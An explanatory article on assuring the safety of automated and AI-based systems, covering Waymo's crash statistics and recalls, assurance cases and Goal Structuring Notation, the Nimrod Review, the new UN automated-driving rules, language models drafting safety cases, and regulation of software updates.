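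In a simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the study itself, and they depend on how well the simulation reproduces the crashes.

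### Criticism of the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

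The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crash and different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts may also contribute to the gap.

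The IIHS is more critical of the reporting system than of Waymo. American companies must report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. The IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports. It concludes that the system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

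Koopman (2025) objects that the human crash rate varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a rate that makes their cars look safer. For example, they might count only crashes that were mostly their car's fault. Waymo's comparison isn't limited to such crashes, but its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Koopman asks whether even an average driver is the right standard.

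Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, which includes drunk drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, offers a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The study is not fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

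Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the human injury rate were only half as high as Waymo estimates, its cars would still have 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A comparison with careful drivers in new cars would probably show a smaller difference, but the available data cannot show how much smaller.

Averages can also hide particular dangers, which Koopman calls risk hot-spots. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A fleet could reduce injuries overall and still regularly make a mistake that competent drivers don't make.

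### New software and old miles

The zero-failure rule assumes that the machine stays the same, but manufacturers keep changing its software. Koopman argues that each update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A new version can bring back an old bug or drive differently in situations that the previous version handled well, and miles driven before the update provide no information about either.

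Suppose the truck's maker releases new software every month, so its 100 trucks run only about 33,000 hours with each version. If none of them fails to stop in that time, the rule lets the maker claim only that the rate is at most 9 × 10⁻⁵ failed stops an hour, 360 times the target. The maker can count earlier hours too, but only if it has good reason to believe the update did not make the truck more dangerous.

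That belief needs to be very strong. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a flaw that makes the truck fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters. Even if the previous version had a perfect record, a new version's expected failure rate before testing would be one in 100,000 encounters from such flaws alone, which is 25 times what the designers allow.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them into smaller groups would make the statistics less certain. Most of the miles are recent, since the fleet has grown quickly. The combined record is good evidence about Waymo's service so far and some evidence about the company's ability to release safe updates. It cannot show that the next version is safe, and for that Waymo relies on separate checks and a safety case before each release.

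Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanged system is normally wrong. He and his colleagues have since extended their calculations to cover changes in a car or its use, but he reports that strong claims remain hard to prove.

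## Assurance cases

A fault tree, a proof and a clean test record each cover part of the truck, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify letting it work among people. An *assurance case* sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is often called a safety case in law and industry.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops within 1.6 m". *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as the results of 500 brake tests. The *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that 500 stops on the most slippery permitted floor also cover the rest of the warehouse. People who write safety cases often leave this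 rule unstated, which makes it hard to challenge.

Assurance cases can be very long. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions one for an air traffic control system that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Readers easily lose the argument in a document of that size, so many engineers draw it. The most popular way is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Its main elements are:

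| Element | Meaning | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Rectangle |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Parallelogram |
| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | Circle |
| Context | The conditions or definitions that apply to a goal | Rectangle with rounded ends |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without supporting it | Oval marked "A" |

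Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context and assumptions. A small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet.

A short case for the truck, written as a list, might be:

- Goal 1: The truck fails to stop for a person at most once in 1,000 years of operation.
  - Context 1: The truck works only within its operational design domain, in aisles 1 to 30.
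  - Assumption 1: With the railings in place, someone steps out too close to a given truck only once in 125 years.
  - Strategy 1: Consider the hardware, the braking program and the person detector separately.
    - Goal 2: Hardware failures use at most 92 per cent of the permitted failed stops.
      - Solution 1: The fault tree and the failure records behind it.
    - Goal 3: The program brakes in time for anything the scanner reports.
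      - Solution 2: The machine-checked proof.
    - Goal 4: The detector misses at most one in 100 people at the side of the aisle.
      - Solution 3: 16,200 recorded approaches without a miss.

On paper the case works, because the hardware leaves 8 per cent of the allowance and the detector uses no more than that. A full case would have many more levels. Goal 4 alone would need the whole argument that AMLAS produces for a learned component.

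### Three defeaters

A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A reviewer could raise these three defeaters against the truck's assurance case.

The recordings in Solution 3 date from before the warehouse installed the railings. A railing hides part of a person's body, and none of the recordings shows how well the detector works when that happens. Goal 4 may still be true, but it is unsupported until the team records new approaches.

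Strategy 1 relies on a proof that covers the braking program but not the rest of the software, including the program that passes its commands to the brakes. Hardware failures and failures to detect people already use the entire allowance, so any further cause of failure would exceed the limit. Losing the stop command when a battery alarm arrives would use another 35 per cent of the allowance. Goals 2, 3 and 4 could therefore all be true and Goal 1 still false. The designers need evidence about the other programs, and a more reliable brake to leave room in the allowance for software failures.

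Assumption 1 may be wrong. Suppose the warehouse pays its workers by the box, and some climb over the railings to save time. Together, the 20 trucks record someone stepping out too close twice a month, which is 1.2 times a year for each truck instead of 0.008. If the detector misses one in 100 of these people, each truck has 0.012 failed stops a year, 12 times the whole allowance. Watching the workers for a week might reveal that the assumption is wrong, but further tests of the detector would not.

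The authors can answer a defeater with evidence, change the machine or the claim, or accept the doubt and say why. Whichever they choose, they should keep the defeater in the case, so that if the warehouse later removes a gate that keeps people from climbing the railings, the next engineer can see why the gate was there.

### When the test itself is in doubt

Doubts about test evidence can undermine a result that seems well above its target. In an example by the safety researchers Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, a detector must be right at least 98 per cent of the time. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. If the tests are sound, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound is about 99.4 per cent. But some labels may be wrong, and the test images may not represent those the camera will capture in use. Allowing for these doubts reduces the estimate to 98.76 per cent and puts its lower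 confidence bound below the 98 per cent target.

Subjective logic, a method of calculating with evidence that one only partly trusts, gives the same estimate if the engineers trust the tests to 98.5 per cent. It treats the other 1.5 per cent as ignorance and splits it evenly between success and failure:

0.985 × 99.5% + 0.015 × 50% = 98.76%

The estimate is still above the target, but it is now much less certain. In this calculation, the 40,000 tests count only as much as about 130 fully trusted ones, and the lower bound drops to about 96.9 per cent. Rechecking the labels would help more than running another 40,000 tests of the same kind, which would hardly help because the same doubts would apply to them.

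The result also depends heavily on the degree of trust, which is a judgement. If the degree of trust were 99.5 per cent instead of 98.5, the lower bound would be about 98.4 per cent and the detector would pass.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when escaped fuel reached a very hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence to find this kind of danger.

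*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found the Nimrod aircraft's safety case full of errors. BAE Systems had left over 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave attributed the poor quality largely to a belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

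The main criticism of assurance cases is that their writers know the conclusion before they start, and usually their employer needs it, so they look for evidence that supports it. Leveson has raised this objection and thinks engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, as a hazard analysis does. An assurance case that starts from the claim that a truck is safe gives no one a reason to watch for hazards such as workers climbing over railings.

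The Nimrod's dangerous combination of fuel and a hot duct had existed for years before anyone wrote a safety case, and a competent case might have led to its removal. The disaster therefore does not show that the aircraft would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

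### Do assurance cases prevent accidents?

Direct evidence that safety cases improve safety is scarce. Supporters often point to Britain's offshore oil industry, which has had to produce them since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. That fire killed 167 people, and no accident on a British platform has been as deadly since. But a new regulator took over at about the same time and companies improved their equipment, so nobody can tell how much safety cases contributed.

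For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and collected the evidence for and against each. Much of that evidence is experience and opinion. It reasonably supports the claim that writing out an argument helps engineers notice gaps, as it did with the truck's exhausted allowance, but it does not show that fewer people get hurt.

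A convincing study of whether assurance cases prevent accidents would be hard to do, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful cases probably take care in other ways too. A more practical experiment would give two groups of reviewers designs with known flaws, one group with an assurance case and the other with the same evidence in an ordinary report, and count how many flaws each group finds.

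### Reviewers, doubts and numbers

An independent reviewer can counter authors' bias, but the reviewer needs enough time and access to check the evidence, and must be able to withhold approval without losing the next contract. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it approved the work when it should not have.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter kind of assurance case, which they call Assurance 2.0. The people writing the case must search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record each one with its answer. They may accept a conclusion only when no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They must also ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

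Evidence strongly supports a safety claim when it is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 approaches without a miss, while one that misses one in 100 has a 5 per cent chance. A clean result is therefore about 15 times as likely with the better detector. A certificate that the developers attended a safety course would be about equally likely with either detector, so it gives the reviewer almost no evidence of how good the detector is.

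Assurance 2.0 improves on assurance cases that record no doubts, but someone still has to think of the right doubts, or "defeaters". For example, a team could answer 50 defeaters about lighting without ever considering how the warehouse pays its workers.

Some researchers want to calculate a level of confidence for the whole assurance case. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that a method's inventors usually supported it with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and showed that the methods can also give implausible answers.

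Two simple rules for combining confidence show how easily this happens. If engineers multiply the confidence in each part of a case, ten parts at 99 per cent give a total of 90 per cent. If a careful author then divides each part in two and is 99 per cent sure of every piece, the total falls to 82 per cent, although the truck has not changed. Averaging can instead make the total too high. Nine parts at 99 per cent and a brake test that nobody has done, counted as zero, average 89 per cent.

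Calculations like Burton and Herd's are still useful for one piece of evidence, because they show how much a doubt matters and what to check next, but a single figure for the whole truck is much harder to defend.

### Cases for driverless vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the assurance case. Koopman led its writing. It gives long lists of topics that a case must cover and mistakes it should avoid, and it calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no number of test miles and no pass mark. The lists draw on other people's experience, which partly addresses the problem of doubts that nobody thinks of. A company could still cover every topic badly, so much depends on the assessor.

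Waymo described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The company considers hazards from the vehicle's design, from its driving behaviour and from running the service. It also assesses how credible its arguments and evidence are, and records counter-arguments alongside the claims they challenge. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But the paper does not contain the full case, so outsiders cannot see which counter-arguments Waymo recorded or how well it answered them. They have to judge the company mainly by its crash record.

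Yu and colleagues drew up two reusable GSN patterns for individual arguments about vision-language-action driving models. One is for arguing that the car rejects a passenger's dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. An analyst fills in the blanks for a particular car and divides each goal by driving situation, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing a junction.

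The second pattern is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. An ordinary hazard analysis lists only dangerous events, so Yu and colleagues also listed "safe events", which describe what should happen when the passenger's instruction is safe to follow. The same instruction can belong in either list, depending on what is around the car.

They applied the patterns to SimLingo, which has a camera as its only sensor. Its simulated vehicles and pedestrians move at random. They do not report how often the model wrongly obeys a dangerous instruction, so their case shows how to organise such an argument but not whether SimLingo could support it. They plan to add patterns for ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions.

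Lee and colleagues see a wider problem with AI systems, because conventional assurance cases assume that engineers specify a system before they build it and can list the ways it could fail, but developers of large models discover many abilities only after training. A supplier may also update a model without telling the company that uses it, and the existing case then no longer describes the system in use.

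### The UN rules on automated driving

Assurance cases are about to become a legal requirement for driverless cars in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two parallel sets of rules, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, for systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and those of the European Union, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

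UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for the binding version, Regulation 185. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or opt out.

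The template already formally exists. Twelve parties voted for it on 24 June and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the meeting's report. It has no common starting date because each country has to put it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

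Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, went through the January draft of the template in detail. The main duties in that draft were:

| Subject | What the manufacturer provides | Who checks it |
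|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Processes for managing risk, including risks from suppliers | The authority audits them |
| Test methods | Evidence that simulations are credible | The authority assesses it |
| Safety case | A description of the system, a safety concept, and claims with arguments and evidence | An independent reviewer, then the authority |
| Driving | A vehicle for testing | The authority may run its own tests |
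| Service | Reports of serious events and regular summaries | The authority receives them |

Under Regulation 185, "the authority" is the body that approves vehicle types in the country where the manufacturer applies. Under the template, it may be an assessor the country designates. During the January negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. One careless authority could therefore let an unsafe car into many countries.

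The quality of this review matters more under the new vehicle rules than under older ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the template but objected to much of it. Nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver, and the draft did not specify how many scenarios are enough, whether the independent reviewer may work for the manufacturer, or what qualifications the reviewer needs. The Alliance thinks a separate department inside the company should be acceptable. It also says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft would require. These are fair questions,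 although car makers have an interest in lighter rules. The Nimrod case shows what can happen when a review is mainly a formality.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries by contrast that if the United States required safety cases without independent evaluation, they could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government usually steps in only after a defect appears on the road. The Alliance replies that American law gives NHTSA no power to approve cars before sale, and says it would prefer audits of the documents.

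The negotiators also had to decide whom a case must protect. The campaign group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations a car has to handle.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

If qualified people are scarce, companies and authorities will be tempted to use language models. In 2024, Sivakumar had GPT-4 write its own versions of three published safety cases and compared them with the originals. The generated versions were moderately accurate and very similar in meaning to the originals, but the model gave different answers when asked again.

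Similarity to an original is a weak measure of quality. Changing "one in 100" to "one in 10" in the truck's Goal 4 leaves the text almost identical but would let the detector use 80 per cent of the allowance instead of 8.

In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2025), Odu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo the easier task of filling in a supplied GSN pattern with supplied details of a system. The models could produce cases that followed the pattern but sometimes misunderstood how its elements relate. Odu and colleagues judged them worse than human experts and recommended that people and models share the work.

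In a 2025 study for NASA, Graydon and Lehman examined proposals of this kind and found too little evidence that models would help to write or assess assurance arguments. All of these models are several generations old, and current ones would probably write better cases. Graydon and Lehman's concern would remain, however, because fluent writing can make a weak argument harder to notice.

Models may be more useful for finding defeaters. Gohar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two systems, and the models found some known defeaters as well as plausible new ones. A good suggestion could prevent an accident, and reviewing a poor one takes a few minutes. The danger is that a team will treat the model's list as complete. If the model has only the truck's documents, its list may omit hazards they don't mention, such as workers climbing over the railings.

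Lee and colleagues propose software that would draft an assurance case, check it and store the approved version. Results from tests and monitoring would feed into the case automatically, which would help keep it up to date. But if the same AI model drafted and checked the case, its blind spots would affect both steps, just as two programs written by the same model tend to share mistakes.

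## Changes after release

An assurance case describes one version of a machine in one set of conditions, and both change once customers start using it. Warehouses buy new equipment, workers find ways around the railings, and the truck's maker receives reports of situations nobody tested. The maker has to respond by changing the truck, and each change could make it more dangerous.

### From a field report to a new version

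Suppose a warehouse starts to use tall trolleys. A worker pushes one into the aisle, and a truck's person detector misses her. The scanner stops the truck in time, so nobody complains. The maker learns of the missed detection only because each truck sends a recording whenever the scanner triggers the brakes and the detector has not detected anyone.

Engineers replay the recording to find the cause. The image is clear, so better lens cleaning would not help. They find that the training pictures include hardly anyone behind a trolley. The team therefore adds "pushing a trolley" to the three postures in its requirements, which raises the number of combinations to test from 54 to 72. The team must record 5,400 approaches to test the 18 new combinations and collect separate pictures for retraining.

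The team then repeats the old tests to check that everything that used to work still does, which is called *regression testing*. The old detector missed nobody in 16,200 approaches. Suppose the retrained one finds people behind trolleys but misses four of the 300 who crouch in dim light with a vest on. That is 0.02 per cent of all the old approaches but 1.3 per cent for that combination, which is over the limit of one in 100, so the engineers have to retrain the detector again. If they repeat this often, they will end up choosing a detector that happens to suit those recordings, so they also need new recordings.

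The maker then releases the new detector in stages. At first it runs on the trucks without controlling them, and engineers review the cases where it disagrees with the old one. Then five trucks use it for a month and encounter about 1,000 people. If it misses none of them, the maker can rule out a miss rate above about one in 330. A small release can therefore catch only gross mistakes, but it limits how many trucks are affected by a mistake. Each truck should keep the old version in case it has to switch back.

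Finally, the team revises the assurance case by listing the trolley as a defeater, adding the new recordings as evidence, and rechecking claims unrelated to trolleys, such as the claim that the detector responds within 100 milliseconds.

### Patching code and retraining a network

When engineers change ordinary code, they can often limit what the change affects. If they add a rule that applies only on the loading dock, they can trace which parts of the program use its result and focus their tests there. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that it uses for every image, so a change meant for the loading dock can also affect how the network handles images from elsewhere.

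Imagine a tiny detector that uses two measurements, the height of an outline (*h*) and how much of the arms and legs it can see (*l*). It reports a person if the score is positive. Retraining changes the score from *h* + *l* − 1 to 1.2*h* + 0.8*l* − 1:

| | *h* | *l* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker behind a trolley | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 (missed) | 0.12 (found) |
| Crouching worker | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.05 (found) | −0.04 (missed) |

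Adjusting a neural network's weights so that it detects one worker can make it miss another worker it previously detected. In a real network with millions of weights, nobody can predict which people it will miss after the change.

The truck could run both the old and new detectors and slow down if either reports a person. If the computer is fast enough to run both, the update could not cause new misses, but the truck would slow down for false alarms from either detector.

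### Why standards discourage learning in the field

A truck could also retrain itself on what its sensors record each day to adapt to its warehouse. Current standards discourage this for safety functions. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against software that reconfigures itself during operation. ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts continued learning only where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

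The main problem with letting each truck's detector keep learning after release is that the tests and the assurance case would describe a detector that no longer exists. After a month, 100 trucks would have 100 different detectors, and an engineer investigating an accident might be unable to reproduce the one that caused it. If workers always jump aside, a truck could also learn that driving at them does no harm. Manufacturers can avoid most of these problems by collecting data in the field, retraining centrally and releasing a fixed version that they have tested.

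### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls are a good test of this process because the company owns its cars, monitors them closely and can update them all within days. Under US law, a software fix for a safety defect counts as a recall even if no car returns to a workshop.

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, some cars wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus they had stopped for,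 and the existing feature moved them past it.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a car in Atlanta did this while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered earlier cases likely (*PE25013 Open Resume*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company released a fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

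The process took eight weeks from the first known case, and the cars stayed in service throughout. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

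The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones there. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the website Bot Mutiny.

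NHTSA's count does not prove that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the investigation continued for almost a year after that. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the update even if they had become less frequent. Outsiders cannot calculate the incident rate without knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses. The later incidents may also have a different cause. If so, Waymo fixed the defect it described but the hazard remained, as it did after several repairs to the Therac-25.

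### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

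Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

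*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

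On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision. By Waymo's account in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. The four recalls compare as follows:

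| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Known incidents | Harm reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | No collisions | Software update, now under review |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | No injuries | Software update and better closure information |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
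| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for an officer | 4,488 | Not stated | One collision | Software update, finished on 6 November |

Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and points to its low rate of injury crashes. That record is strong, but crash statistics are a poor guide to the danger of these incidents. None of the 24 freeway incidents in the table injured anyone, but by the zero-failure rule this supports only the claim that fewer than about one in eight would injure someone, and a construction worker hit at freeway speed would probably die.

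The incidents also show how hard it is to fix a hazard one cause at a time. Waymo first dealt with missed ramp signs, then with cones, and cars still entered closed lanes. Keeping its cars off freeways worked at once because it did not depend on understanding the cause. Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain in a similar way earlier in 2026, when its cars had trouble with flooded roads. While it developed a permanent fix for 3,791 vehicles, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the maps (NHTSA, 2026).

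### The Airbus A320 action

Airlines dealt with a suspected software problem very differently in late 2025. An Airbus A320 pitched down without a command and briefly lost altitude before its autopilot corrected this. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies the flight as probably a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on 30 October.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, an error engineers call a *single event upset*. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) explains that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

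The suspect version of the computer was L104. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify it before the next flight, using version L103+. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Operators of about 6,000 aircraft had to act over a single weekend, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

L104 may have been an improvement that went wrong. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion among safety engineers, cites a FlightGlobal report that links the grounding to an update meant to protect against loss of control. One engineer suggested that a condition in the new code could be more sensitive to flipped bits than the old code was. If so, testing the new function on the ground would probably not have revealed this sensitivity.

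EASA acted on one event and a preliminary analysis that identified the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses for weeks after engineers had found the cause. The worst case was more severe for Airbus, since a structural failure could kill everyone on an airliner, but Airbus also had an easier remedy. The problem affected one version of one computer, and airlines could install another version that was already approved. Waymo had no such option for construction zones, because its June recall covered systems produced since March 2022.

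### Approving changes in advance

Car makers in the United States don't need approval to release a software update. Waymo could therefore fix the school-bus defect quickly, but nobody outside the company had to check the fix, and Waymo filed the recall three weeks after finishing the update. The new UN rules for automated driving add audits and reporting while vehicles are in service. Rules for medical devices and machinery differ.

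Since a change in American law in 2022, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. Its guidance for devices that use AI asks for:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

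The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the plan for an insulin pump that uses a learned component to predict blood sugar might allow retraining on data from more adults if the prediction error stays below a set limit in every age group. Using the pump for children would need a new application.

The safety of such a plan depends on its tests. A company could easily plan an improvement like Waymo's new prediction method in advance, but testing only the method's predictions might not have revealed that cars would drive past school buses.

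The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is expected to evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may disagree about whether the term covers a detector like the truck's, which is trained before sale and does not change afterwards.

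Under the same regulation, a *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. If a warehouse retrained the truck's detector on its own pictures and the detector then missed more people, the warehouse could become legally responsible as the manufacturer. A planned update is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must still tell the outside body about changes that could affect the approval.

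The EU's AI Act was also due to apply to these components. Like the American rule, it requires no new assessment for changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Under a political agreement that EU legislators reached in May 2026 to amend the Act, it would not apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission is to add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. The agreement also postpones the Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products by a year, to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's start date stays the same, so its rules on self-evolving components will apply first. Manufacturers of these components may get an equivalent of the American plan, depending on what the Commission adds.
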